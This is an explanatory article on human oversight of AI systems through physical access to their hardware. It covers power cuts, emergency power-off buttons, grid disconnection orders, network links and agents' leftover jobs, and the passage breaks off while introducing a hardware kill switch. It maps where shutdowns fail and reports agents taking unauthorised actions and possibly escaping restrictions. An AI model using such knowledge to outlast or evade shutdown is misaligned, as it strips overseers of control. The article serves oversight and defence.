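# Human oversight of running AI systems through physical access to their hardware

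## The parts of a running AI system that an engineer can reach

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor the system in use and can intervene in what it does. Most of this work happens at a screen, where someone reads outputs, corrects them or types a command to stop the program. But every AI system also runs on physical equipment, such as the racks of a data centre or the computer inside a robot or a car. A person standing next to that equipment can switch off its power, unplug its network cables, cover its cameras, pull out processors or alter the contents of its memory. How reliably these actions stop or change the system as intended is a question of controllability, and it depends a good deal on which part the person touches.

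The mathematician Alan Turing (1951) mentioned turning off a thinking machine's power in passing in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk that the BBC's Third Programme broadcast on 15 May of that year. He said that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people could keep it subservient, for instance "by turning off the power at strategic moments", he said that they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He did not discuss whether the switch would work, or how the person holding it would recognise a strategic moment.

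Research on oversight has since taken up the second problem. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat oversight as a way of reducing risk, and argue that it is effective only when the person in charge meets four conditions:

- **Epistemic access**: the person knows enough about the system and the situation to see that a risk is near and which action would reduce it.
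- **Causal power**: the person can make a real difference to the system or to its effects.
- **Self-control**: the person can choose an action and carry it through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching over a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, add fatigue, intoxication and threats from somebody else.
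- **Fitting intentions**: the person wants to reduce the risk. An attacker who gets hired as an overseer fails this condition while perhaps meeting all the others.

Causal power is the only item on this list that physical access supplies. A rack of servers looks much the same from the outside whether its model is translating recipes or helping an intruder, so an engineer standing at the breaker cannot tell by looking when to pull it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about intervention in general, that an overseer must be able to recognise when to act as well as have the means to do it. The paper also defines oversight as a deliberate activity, so a cleaner who stops a machine by tripping over its power cable is not overseeing it. Organisations have to assign oversight to particular people and train them for it.

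An engineer can have less causal power over a system than it seems. Sterz and colleagues call controls that only seem to influence a system "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. A mains switch is a pseudo-option if batteries keep the system running, and so is the plug of one server if copies of the model are running elsewhere. An engineer has to know what the equipment behind a switch or cable is doing to know what effect using it will have.

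### One request through a language model

When someone types a question to a chatbot, the text travels over the network to a data centre, where routing software picks a replica, which is one complete running copy of the model. The question goes to a host computer, a fairly ordinary server with its own processor, memory and drives. Software on the host splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and sends them to the accelerators. An accelerator is a processor, usually a GPU, built for the arithmetic that AI models need. It does most of the inference, which is the running of a trained model to produce outputs.

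The accelerators first process the whole question at once, a stage engineers call prefill. They keep the intermediate results in the key-value cache, the language model's working memory of the text so far. In the next stage, decode, the model generates the reply one token at a time. *The GPU Needs an Operating System* (Nourai and Bastani, 2026) describes how, for each token, the GPU reads the cache and the model's weights from its memory. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model responds. Each new token adds to the cache, and the step repeats until the reply is complete. The host turns the tokens back into text and sends it over the network.

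A model generates a reply quickly, but not instantly. Nourai and Bastani ran Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on eight GPUs. With almost no other load, each token took about 19 milliseconds. At that speed, a 400-token reply would take nearly eight seconds, and an engineer who cut the power halfway through would leave the user with half an answer. Pulling the network cable would look the same to the user, but the GPUs might well keep computing the rest of the reply.

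Large services often divide the work further. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two open models, describes a deployment on eleven GPUs in which seven do only prefill and four do only decode. When a prefill GPU finishes a prompt, the software moves the key-value cache to a decode GPU. Each prefill GPU has 240 GiB in the host's memory, which keeps the processed text of earlier turns after the GPU has discarded it. Within a few seconds, the state of a single conversation may therefore be on two GPUs and a host, and unplugging one of them does not necessarily remove it.

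### Where the model is stored, and why one copy needs several accelerators

While a model runs, its weights sit in accelerator memory. If space is short, operators can move some of the weights to the host's memory and fetch them when needed, and they can move the key-value cache to the host or to storage, as *Dynamic HBM Repartitioning for Multi-Turn MoE Serving* (2026) explains. Accelerator memory and host memory both lose their contents when power is removed, but operators can restart the model from its checkpoint, a copy saved on permanent storage.

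NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3*, a set of instructions for running Moonshot's larger successor model, tells operators to first download the checkpoint to storage that all the servers share, which can take several hours. The first launch of the serving software, which includes loading the weights into the GPUs, can then take tens of minutes. A power cut destroys the running copy but leaves the checkpoint in storage intact. Ordinary inference does not change the weights, so the reloaded model is the same as before.

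The key-value cache belongs to one conversation and has no master copy. If it is lost, the accelerators can recompute it from the text of the conversation, provided that the text still exists somewhere. Recomputation also happens when nothing has failed. When Nourai and Bastani ran Kimi K2 on their eight GPUs, the cache kept running out of room, so the software discarded entries and had to process long stretches of text again, which users would have noticed as a delay.

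Simple arithmetic shows why one replica fills several accelerators. At one byte per weight,

1,000,000,000,000 weights × 1 byte = 1,000,000,000,000 bytes = 1 terabyte (TB), or 1,000 gigabytes (GB).

A GPU with 96 GB of memory, the kind that Nourai and Bastani used, holds less than a tenth of the model's weights. Eleven would just hold them all, leaving very little memory for any conversation. In practice, running the model takes more. vLLM's *Kimi-K2-Instruct*, a guide to running the one-byte version of Kimi K2, gives sixteen GPUs as the minimum for long texts on a common type of card.

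Engineers can shrink the weights by storing them less precisely. In the version that Nourai and Bastani ran, Kimi K2 took up 554 GB, a little over half a byte per weight. Their eight 96 GB cards held 768 GB, which left 214 GB for the cache and everything else, and they ran short of memory.

Kimi K3 is an example of how a model is divided among GPUs. AMD (2026) went through its 2.78 trillion weights one tensor at a time (a tensor is a block of numbers in the model). The saved weights take up 1.56 TB, and AMD runs the model on eight GPUs with 288 GiB (about 309 GB) of memory each. Each GPU holds 205 GB, which is more than an even share of 195 GB because every GPU keeps its own copy of some of the smaller tensors. A single conversation of a million tokens, the longest the model can handle, adds an estimated 15 GB or so to each GPU.

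AMD's software splits each of the model's large matrices across all eight GPUs, so every card holds about an eighth of nearly everything and processing any token requires all eight. Pulling out one card therefore stops the whole replica, rather than removing an eighth of what the model can do, unless the operators have built in fault tolerance, the ability to keep working when parts fail. NVIDIA spreads one replica of the same model over 16 or 32 GPUs, depending on their type, so losing a single card can affect even more GPUs. In the *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* tests, by contrast, the model was small enough for each GPU to hold a complete copy, so removing a card would take away one of eleven copies. An engineer can't tell which arrangement is in use by looking at the front of the rack.

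### One control cycle of a robot

A robot's model outputs movement, which changes what the sensors pick up next. Many recent robots use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) analyses a typical one, π0, on a robot with two arms and three cameras. In each cycle, a vision encoder converts three small images into 256 tokens each, and the instruction adds about 32 more. A language model processes these 800 tokens, and a smaller network, the action expert, then produces the next 50 actions for the robot's 14 joints, starting from noise and refining the result in ten steps.

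This model is much smaller than Kimi K3. It has about 2.7 billion weights, which take up 5.4 GB at two bytes each. A high-end robot computer can have 128 GB of memory, so the whole model fits on one board inside the robot. Jiang and colleagues also consider robots whose model runs on a nearby server or in a distant data centre. These robots send images over the network and receive actions back. Someone with physical access to such a robot can reach its sensors and motors, but the weights are stored elsewhere.

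The model's commands pass through a series of faster, simpler controllers, which Zhang and Deng (2026) describe in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*. The model typically issues target positions for the joints 5 to 50 times a second. A joint controller, running up to 1,000 times a second, compares each target with the joint's actual position and calculates a turning force. Another controller converts that force into a motor current, and the motor driver, running faster still, keeps the current steady. None of these controllers uses the camera images. If the arm meets an obstacle, the joint controller applies more force as the gap between target and actual position grows, until something gives way or a limit trips.

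The boundary between model and controller varies between systems. *Introducing Helix 02*, the robot maker Figure's account of its humanoid's software, describes three layers. A slow network interprets the scene and the instruction, a faster one sets joint targets 200 times a second, and the lowest, which handles balance and contact, sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second. The lowest layer is also a learned network, with 10 million weights, and it replaced more than 100,000 lines of hand-written code. An engineer who wanted to disconnect the AI from this robot would first have to decide whether to disconnect the network that keeps it balanced.

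Because a model needs time to compute, it usually sends actions in batches, which roboticists call chunks. Zhang and Deng put a typical chunk at half a second to two seconds of movement. While the robot carries out a chunk, nothing that the cameras pick up can alter it. *From Tabletop to Walking Bot* (2026) describes a four-legged robot whose arm received ten actions as a single trajectory, at five actions a second. If the model stopped just after sending a trajectory, the arm could keep moving for two more seconds. A separate process sent commands to the legs 50 times a second and set their speed to zero between the model's outputs. In *Scaling VLA Serving Under Robotic Execution Constraints* (2026), the controller pauses the robot when the queue of actions runs empty. Stopping the model therefore does stop these robots, but after a delay that can differ between limbs.

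### Where people can intervene

"Shutdown" can mean several different acts. A person can open a breaker, pull a cable or take out a card, and the effect does not depend on any software. A software command, such as an instruction to end the serving process, works only if the software that receives it is running and carries it out. Ditz and colleagues count shutdown commands among the normal tools of oversight, and these commands are usually the sensible choice, but other software can reverse them. In the deployment that NVIDIA describes, an automatic check sends each serving process a small test request and waits three seconds for a response. If none comes, Kubernetes, the program that manages the workloads, restarts the process, sometimes when it was only busy with a long prompt. An engineer who ends a process but leaves Kubernetes running should therefore expect Kubernetes to restart it.

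Engineers can also switch many servers on or off over a network through a management controller, a small separate computer inside the server. The controller works whatever the server's main software is doing, so engineers need not rely on the AI system's own software. But it has its own software and passwords, and an attacker who obtained them could switch the server on or off too.

The table sets out the points at which people can act on the hardware.

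| Point | What an intervention changes | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Computation stops; the weights and key-value cache vanish from volatile memory | Yes, by reloading a checkpoint; unsaved work is lost |
| Network | Requests, replies and remote commands stop; the model stays in memory | Yes, by reconnecting |
| Sensors | The model computes its actions from missing or altered inputs; the weights stay the same | Usually; movements already made are not reversible |
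| Processors | The replica slows down or stops | Yes, by refitting undamaged parts and reloading |
| Memory | Altering the cache affects current conversations; altering the weights affects every later response | Cache: yes, by recomputing from the text. Weights: only with a clean checkpoint |
| Motors | Commands no longer produce movement; the model may go on computing | Usually, though not if the robot has fallen or dropped its load |

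An engineer who can reach a machine cannot necessarily reach every part of it. NVIDIA supplies customers with replacement power supplies, fans, memory modules and data drives for its DGX B300 AI server. The *DGX B300 Service Manual* has chapters on replacing all of these, but none on replacing a GPU. The server maker Lenovo does publish a GPU procedure for one of its machines, *Rear B200 GPU replacement (trained technician only)*. It restricts the job to technicians certified by Lenovo's own service organisation, a restriction that does not apply to the power cord.

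## Cutting the power to a data centre

Anyone who can reach the back of a server can shut it off by pulling out all its power cords. Most data-centre servers have at least two power supplies on separate circuits, so that they keep running if one circuit fails. An engineer who pulls only one cord will probably see a warning light and no other effect. An administrator can do nearly the same thing as pulling every cord remotely, through the server's management controller, which stays on and can start the server again.

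Opening the breakers that feed a rack normally stops every server in it. It can also idle still-powered accelerators in neighbouring racks if they were running part of the same replica. A person can also cut the power to the room, the building or the whole site.

| Where | Who can act | How fast | What may keep the computers running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | A technician at the machine, or an administrator using the management controller | Seconds | A second power supply |
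| Rack | A technician at the rack's breakers | Seconds | Batteries in the rack |
| Room | In some rooms, anyone who can reach an emergency power off (EPO) button | At once | Batteries inside servers, if nobody has wired them to the button |
| Building | The site's electrical staff or the fire service | As long as it takes to reach the switchgear | Generators, unless someone stops them too |
| Grid connection | The site's staff, the utility or the grid operator | At once for a breaker; up to 30 minutes under one Texas order | UPS batteries, then generators |

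The further a switch is from the servers, the more backup equipment there is between them, so the largest breaker on the site is often the least effective one for stopping an AI system.

### Why the computers keep running without the grid

If an engineer opens the breaker between a data centre and the grid, the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) takes over immediately and the servers keep running. According to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation's (NERC) January 2025 *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, the UPS batteries only have to cover a brief dip in the supply or, if the grid has gone altogether, the time a backup generator needs to start. The generator then feeds the UPS, and the servers can run for as long as there is fuel.

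Sites arrange their backup power equipment differently. In a centralised design, each uninterruptible power supply (UPS) supports about 2 to 5 megawatts of equipment. Other sites put small units of 3 to 4 kilowatts in the racks, so a technician who opens a rack's breakers may leave its servers running on battery. In a third design, a heavy flywheel keeps a generator turning while a clutch connects a diesel engine. After a disturbance, staff usually have to switch a flywheel system back to the grid by hand.

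NERC's review also contains a detailed record of data centres leaving the grid. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a transmission line in the area served by Dominion, a Virginia utility. Automatic equipment tried several times to reconnect the line, and each attempt caused another fault. During the faults, the voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

| Time since the first fault | Event |
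|---|---|
| 0 seconds | First voltage dip, lasting 42 milliseconds |
| 0.5 seconds | Second dip, 66 milliseconds |
| 16 seconds | Third dip, 58 milliseconds; about 1,260 MW of data-centre load leaves the grid |
| 21 seconds | Fourth dip, 50 milliseconds |
| 76 and 82 seconds | Fifth and sixth dips |
| Hours later | The 1,260 MW returns |

The third voltage dip mattered because some data centres count them. After a set number, typically three within a minute, their equipment moves the site to backup power, where it stays until someone reconnects it manually. About 1,500 MW of load left the grid in all, and the utility's equipment disconnected none of it. An engineer who opens the grid breaker makes the same disconnection that these sites make automatically to keep their computers running.

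To stop the computers, people have to cut the supply between the UPS and the servers, or shut down both the mains supply and the backup equipment. On 1 March 2026, firefighters shut off the mains supply and the generators at an Amazon data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Objects had struck the building at around 4:30 p.m. local time and started a fire, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted*. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* connects the outage with Iranian attacks that day, but Amazon did not confirm the connection. More than five hours after the impact, Amazon was still waiting for permission to turn the power back on. So the people who can stop a data centre's computers may not work for its operator, and the operator may have no say in when the machines restart.

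Backup power can also fail. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports survey results from the Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability. Operators named UPS failures most often as a cause of their power-related outages, followed by failures of generators and of the transfer switches that move a site from one supply to another. An engineer who opens the grid breaker therefore can't be sure whether the computers will stop or keep running.

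The sound of generators does not show that a data centre's servers have power. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Time Meeting 9-02-2025* (2025) describes an outage on 29 August 2025, which staff at the American laboratory noticed when the diesel generators started. An uninterruptible power supply had failed, taking 1.2 MW of equipment offline, including up to 40 racks of computing servers that had no power while the generators ran.

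### The emergency power off button

An emergency power-off (EPO) system is meant to disconnect everything in a computer room at once, despite the backup equipment. Pressing the button signals the breakers that feed the room to open. A well-designed system cuts the output of the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) as well as the mains, since otherwise the batteries would take over.

Emergency power-off (EPO) buttons originated in fire safety, not in worry about what computers might do. *Averting Disaster With the EPO Button* (Miller, 2007) traces them to a 1959 fire at the Pentagon that destroyed three IBM mainframes and caused $6.9 million of damage. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) then began writing rules for computer rooms. An EPO button lets firefighters cut the power quickly and stops the fans and cooling units, which would otherwise keep moving air through the room.

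In the United States, the main requirement comes from Article 645 of the NFPA's National Electrical Code. EC&M's *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained* (2018) describes the article as a trade. Many computer rooms have a raised floor with cables underneath, and cooling units blow air through the same space. The code's general rules for wiring in such spaces are strict, because a burning cable could spread smoke through the room. Article 645 allows cheaper and more flexible wiring there, including some plastic-coated conduit that installers need not fasten down. In return, the room must have an approved means of disconnecting all the electronic equipment in the room or in designated zones. It must also have a similar means of disconnecting its dedicated cooling and ventilation and closing the fire and smoke dampers.

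Electrical Contractor's *Applying Article 645* lists six conditions, including the disconnect, fire-resistant walls and limits on who may enter the room. NFPA kept the disconnection requirement for modular data centres when it drafted a later edition of the code.

Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *NEC 645 Might Not be for You* points out that Article 645 is optional, so a designer who follows the ordinary wiring rules does not have to meet its conditions, including the power-off button. Mission Critical, a trade magazine, reached a similar conclusion about the 2011 edition of the code and judged that sites with overhead cables or no raised floor probably do not need Article 645.

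There is also an exemption for "critical operations data systems", which must run continuously for reasons of public safety, emergency management, national security or business continuity. Business continuity could cover many commercial AI services. To use the exemption, a site needs smoke detection, fire suppression and suitable underfloor cables. It also needs an approved procedure for cutting the power and airflow, and qualified staff on hand at all times to show emergency crews how to do it. Firefighters can still get the power cut, but they must first find one of these staff.

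Operators have good reason to want EPO buttons removed. Miller reports figures collected from UPS vendors by Richard Sawyer, a data-centre engineer. One vendor recorded 20 EPO incidents between January 2002 and June 2003, 13% of all its UPS failures. Another found that EPO buttons accounted for 26% of failures due to human error, often involving delivery people, vendors or cleaners. At a financial institution with $3 trillion under management, a delivery person trying to open a door pressed the red EPO button rather than a grey button. These figures are almost twenty years old and come from companies that sell backup power, so they are weak evidence of how often accidental shutdowns happen now. But TechTarget's *What is an emergency power off (EPO) button?* also describes people mistaking the button for a door release as a common cause of past outages.

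On 29 August 2021, somebody accidentally pressed an emergency button and cut the power to part of New York's subway control centre. Mass Transit's *MTA's Aug. 29 power outage attributed to human error* gives the times from an engineering investigation. The utility's supply dipped at 8:25 p.m. and several pieces of mechanical equipment stopped. The button, which had no protective cover, was pressed at 9:06, and everything connected to one power distribution unit lost power. Staff did not reset the breakers until 10:30, and all systems were back to normal at 11:15. The investigators blamed the delay partly on poor monitoring of the power distribution. Newsday reported that more than 600 passengers on 80 trains were stranded. Many climbed down onto the tracks, which prolonged the stoppage because crews then had to search the tunnels.

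Miller describes a disgruntled technician who deliberately pressed the emergency power-off button on 15 April 2007 at the data centre that controlled California's electricity grid. He had all the causal power that Sterz and colleagues require of an overseer, but plainly lacked the fitting intentions they also require.

Covers, alarms and signs can reduce the risk without removing the button. UC San Diego's *Emergency Power Off* describes a computer room with a button under a protective cover at each exit. If there is any danger, people are told to contact staff first, and to press a button themselves if nobody is available. US government rules for cloud services, reproduced in Cloudaware's *PE-10 Emergency Shutoff (M)(H)*, require labelled and covered shutoff switches near more than one exit. A data centre that hosts government work may therefore need a switch even where the electrical code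 doesn't require one.

Even a working emergency power-off (EPO) button can leave a server running if the server has its own battery. IBM's *Computer room emergency power off* describes an older server whose internal battery keeps it running when someone triggers the room's EPO. To prevent this, an installer has to run a cable from the room's EPO system to a panel on the back of the server. The room's button then disconnects the internal battery as well as the power cords. The installer must move a small switch to make room for the plug, and from then on the server will not start unless the cable is in place, so someone will notice a missing cable the next time they try to turn the server on.

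IBM presents the connection as a choice, with the drawback that everything in volatile memory is lost when the battery disconnects. An owner who cares most about data might leave the cable out. Racks with their own batteries presumably pose the same problem. Before relying on an EPO button, staff would need to test it with the batteries charged and check that every server stops.

### When a grid operator can order a data centre off

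A utility or grid operator can also disconnect a data centre. Texas has gone further than most places in writing this power into law, with the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (SB 6), which took effect in June 2025. The law grants several separate powers, at least one of which allows the computers to keep running, although Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* reported that people were calling it a "kill switch".

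The first concerns "firm load shed", the deliberate disconnection of customers to save the grid from collapse. Utilities must have a protocol for disconnecting certain large customers in such an emergency, and must install any equipment this requires before connecting them. The requirement applies only to customers connected after 31 December 2025, and exempts some critical industrial and natural gas facilities. This part of the act refers to customers connected at transmission voltage, the high voltage used on long-distance lines, and doesn't mention the 75 MW threshold that Utility Dive reports.

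The 75 MW threshold appears in the act's standards for connecting new or expanded sites, though regulators may lower it. These standards cover sites with enough backup generation to meet at least half of their own demand. If the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, has used nearly all its other options, it can have the utility order such a site to either reduce its load or start its generators. An AI company could therefore comply by starting its generators and keep all its accelerators running.

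SB 6 also sets up a paid service in which customers with a demand of at least 75 MW agree to reduce it when ERCOT expects an emergency. They get at least 24 hours' notice, which the act does not require for the compulsory measures.

The Public Utility Commission of Texas applied stricter terms to an AI data centre on 24 July 2026, according to *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*, an analysis by the law firm White & Case. The developer Crusoe, in partnership with Google, planned a 260 MW data centre behind the same grid connection as an existing 265.5 MW wind farm. The commission approved the plan on condition that the data centre can disconnect completely from the ERCOT grid within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction, without compensation. ERCOT must give at least 60 minutes' notice, but only "when practicable".

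The companies objected that another Crusoe data centre behind the same wind farm already had to shed 265.5 MW. Together the two would have to shed 525.5 MW, about twice what the wind farm could produce, which the companies called double-counting. The commission replied that if only one data centre shut down, the other would use the wind farm's output and none of it would reach the grid. Crusoe also argued that 30-minute shutdowns could damage hardware across whole clusters of servers and destroy data. The commission treated this as a commercial risk that the developer had accepted in exchange for a faster connection.

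Both the act and the order are meant to stop data centres drawing power from the grid in an emergency, whatever their computers are doing. They differ from the bills that would let officials shut down an AI system because of the danger it poses. White & Case suggest that the 30-minute rule could encourage developers to install long-lasting batteries or build sites that run entirely on their own supply. If so, disconnecting a data centre from the grid would be less likely to stop its computers, even though the rule makes disconnection easier.

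### What a sudden stop costs

A power cut that reaches the servers erases their volatile memory, which may hold evidence of what the system was doing. Reloading the model from its checkpoint is only part of the recovery. Donnellan and colleagues note that even a brief interruption can lead to a long recovery, because staff have to restart systems, bring copies of data back into agreement and replace damaged equipment.

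In Uptime's 2025 survey, 57% of operators said their most recent major outage had cost more than $100,000, and one in five said it had cost more than $1 million. These figures cover all kinds of outages, few of them deliberate. A planned shutdown should cost less because staff can first save their work and move users elsewhere. At a site that trains models, customers may not notice a shutdown, but the operator loses any work done since the last checkpoint. Staff at these sites already stop and restart training runs when components fail, so they have some practice.

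A partial power cut can overheat a data centre by stopping the cooling while some servers keep running. An EPO button avoids this because it also stops the servers, which then produce no more heat. At Brookhaven, the failed UPS shut down all the chillers and water pumps while many computers were still running. The room overheated, and staff began switching off computing equipment to reduce the load. An engineer who cuts a building's supply but leaves some servers on batteries could cause the same overheating, and would then have to shut down the remaining machines quickly.

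The largest effects are outside the building. Power stations have to match their output to demand from moment to moment. When a big customer suddenly stops drawing power, generation exceeds the remaining demand, and the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz (Hz). Voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines.

On 22 July 2026, data centres in Virginia caused the largest load transfer that PJM, the regional grid operator, had ever experienced. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a presentation to PJM's members, describes the event and gives Dominion's preliminary findings. At 7:56 a.m., a conductor on a transmission line pulled free of its fitting, apparently because of badly tightened bolts. Protective equipment isolated the fault correctly. Twenty-four seconds after the line first opened, 2,970 MW of data-centre load moved to backup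 power. This raised the grid voltage, which led other data centres to disconnect a further 1,099 MW about a minute later.

PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, a little less than the sum of the two waves. Dominion's own load fell by 22% from one minute to the next (17,448 to 13,579 MW). The frequency reached 60.092 Hz, compared with 60.047 Hz in the 2024 event. PJM told power stations to reduce their output and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, and the data centres returned to the grid within half an hour. PJM reported no significant effect on reliability.

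The second wave is worrying for anyone planning an emergency shutdown, because one group of data centres leaving the grid caused others to leave. Grid operators also can't easily predict when this will happen. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that NERC examined 33,282 MW of operating data-centre load, and that grid models could not predict how 77% of it would behave in a disturbance. NERC issued its highest level of alert in May 2026.

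NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals for new rules to the federal energy regulator in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). As Wharton described them in August, NERC's first standards would require better data for modelling how large sites disconnect and recover. Rules on which disturbances a data centre must tolerate without disconnecting from the grid are due in 2027.

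Until then, anyone who has to shut down several very large data centres together would be wise to warn the grid operator and do it in stages. A 260 MW site that reduced its load evenly over the 30 minutes the Texas order allows would shed less than 9 MW a minute.

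## Disconnecting networks and using stop circuits built into servers

Unplugging a network cable is less disruptive than cutting the power, because the model and any evidence of what it was doing stay in memory and the power grid loses no load. But the accelerators can keep computing, and other machines can keep carrying out instructions the system sent earlier. The effect depends on which link the engineer disconnects.

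| Link | What stops | What can keep running | Where a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre to the internet | Requests and commands from outside | Work that needs only local machines | Traffic on the site's other internet connections |
| Agent to model | The agent's next decision | The command in progress, and jobs the agent started elsewhere | Logs on the machines that the agent used |
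| Accelerator to accelerator | The whole replica | Other replicas | The replica still answers a test request |

### What each link carries

A chatbot does nothing between requests, so disconnecting its data centre from the internet soon leaves it idle. An AI agent may keep working without requests from outside, because it is a program that repeatedly prompts a model for its next step and carries out that step with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, told a conference in September 2025 that agents would increasingly work in the background on tasks lasting many days, according to The Next Platform's *OpenAI Lays Out The Principles Of Global-Scale Computing*. If the agent's program, tools and model are all in the same building, it can continue any work that doesn't need the internet. Disconnecting the site may also cut off the staff's remote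 access. Large sites tend to have several internet connections, and traffic moves to another when one fails, so unplugging a single cable may not disconnect the site.

An agent's program often runs on a different machine from its model, perhaps on an office laptop while the model is in a distant data centre. At each step, the program sends the model the text so far, the model replies with a command, and the program runs the command and reports the result. Cutting the link between them stops the agent from making new decisions, usually within one step, while the model can still serve other people. A customer can do this without going near the accelerators. However, the command in progress still finishes, and the program may try to reconnect, or switch to another company's model if it has been set up to do so.

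The links between accelerators are much faster. VentureBeat reports 1.8 terabytes a second for each GPU in NVIDIA's Blackwell generation and 3.6 for its successor, Rubin. A model like Kimi K3, which AMD splits across eight GPUs, needs this speed because the GPUs must combine their partial results many times for every token. If someone cuts one GPU's links, the others wait for its results until the software times out and reports an error. In many eight-GPU servers these links are tracks on a circuit board, so there is no cable to pull. If operators have put prefill and decode on separate GPUs, cutting the link between them blocks new replies, but a decode GPU can still finish any reply whose key-value cache it already holds.

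Some researchers would rather slow these links than cut them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 ways of using hardware to enforce rules on AI. One, which came out of a US government request for comment, would limit each chip to less than 1 gigabyte a second when it communicates with chips outside an approved group. A transfer that takes one second at Blackwell's full speed would then take half an hour. The limit is meant to stop people from assembling enough chips to train a leading model. It would not affect a model small enough to run inside one group. Ansari rates the chip-level version as speculative. Nobody has worked out what limit would block such training without also blocking ordinary scientific computing, and companies have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights over normal internet connections.

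### Instructions already running elsewhere

Suppose that at 2:00 an agent starts a four-hour job on a rented cloud server, and at 2:05 an engineer ends the agent's program. The cloud server already has complete instructions, so it keeps running the job until 6:00. Unplugging the agent's computer or cutting power to the accelerators that run the model would not stop it. The engineer has to know the job exists and cancel it on the cloud server. An agent can also leave behind a scheduled task that starts next week, or send a request that another agent carries out. The first sign of a missed job may be an unexpected bill or a complaint from the owner of another machine.

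Staff can limit the damage by cancelling the agent's credentials, the passwords and keys that let it use other systems. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product, Agent Kill Switch, that does this, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. An operator can use it to halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. Cancelling credentials should stop a leftover program the next time it has to log in, but it may not interrupt a job that has already logged in.

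The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on the problem on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. It wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately, and warns that this may take more than stopping the AI process, according to the journalist Graham Turner in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. Staff should also be able to restrict the agent's network access quickly and interrupt its communication with the infrastructure that runs the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that the NCSC recommends separating the agent, its supporting infrastructure and the inference service where possible. Staff cannot unplug the agent from the model if they all run on one server.

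The NCSC sets out two scales of four levels each:

- **Network restriction** runs from unrestricted network access at the lowest level to no external access at the highest, with the model hosted locally.
- **Compute isolation** runs from an agent that shares a machine with other workloads, with nothing separating them, to one that has dedicated hardware.

An agent at the top of both scales is fairly easy to stop physically. The organisation's staff can reach the machine that holds the weights, switching it off interrupts nobody else's work, and the agent has had no way to start jobs on outside machines. An agent at the bottom of both scales may have left jobs running anywhere, and switching off its machine also stops everything else running there.

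Many agents are useful only because they can reach other systems. For these agents, the NCSC recommends blocking all connections by default and allowing only those the task needs. Where a fixed list gives too little control, a proxy (a program all traffic must pass through) can require a person to approve each unusual connection. The NCSC also recommends short-lived credentials, which limit how long a forgotten job can keep logging in, and logs that nobody can alter, which help staff see which systems the agent has reached. It suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more people can intervene, and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

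The NCSC warns that an agent might find a weakness in its restrictions and escape, so it advises using several layers and testing them regularly. It gave this advice after the UK's AI Security Institute reported an incident of its own. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, writes in a summary that human vigilance matters more than technical barriers when agents are more capable.

### A data centre designed to be cut off

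*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), from the American research institute RAND, applies isolation to a whole building to protect trained models from theft and tampering by the most advanced state attackers. Its design divides the facility into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, devices that let data through in one direction only. A simple data diode has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a detector at the other, so no software can send anything back. Since a model has to receive questions and return answers, such a building needs separate one-way paths in and out. For the most critical components, engineers would use formal methods, which means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification.

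RAND considers the technology proven enough to build these facilities today, and recommends starting detailed design and prototypes. It accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

Disconnecting an AI data centre from networks would limit how people could use it. In their March 2026 slides, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer (of RAND) and Young considered how to protect an AI data centre from a state attacker. They chose a system that is available only some of the time and whose users can tolerate delays. It has no networking, its software does not change, and very few people work on site. Such a system might suit an analyst who sends in a batch of documents and waits for the results. An agent that needs to search the web at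 every step could not run there, and staff would find it hard to fix a newly discovered software flaw quickly.

A model in such a building has little chance of starting jobs elsewhere, which makes it easier to stop. But without a network nobody can send a stop command from outside, and with so few people on site there may be nobody near a breaker. Comer and Young planned for outside attackers. An operator who also worried about the model itself would have to decide who stays close enough to cut the power.

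### Circuits that stop a processor

Walking to a rack takes minutes. A stop circuit built into the server could stop a processor far sooner, without relying on any software running on that processor. The circuit uses fixed logic, unlike a management controller, which runs its own software.

The Princeton student Joey Forzani (2026), in *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, designed one for GPUs. It works in three steps:

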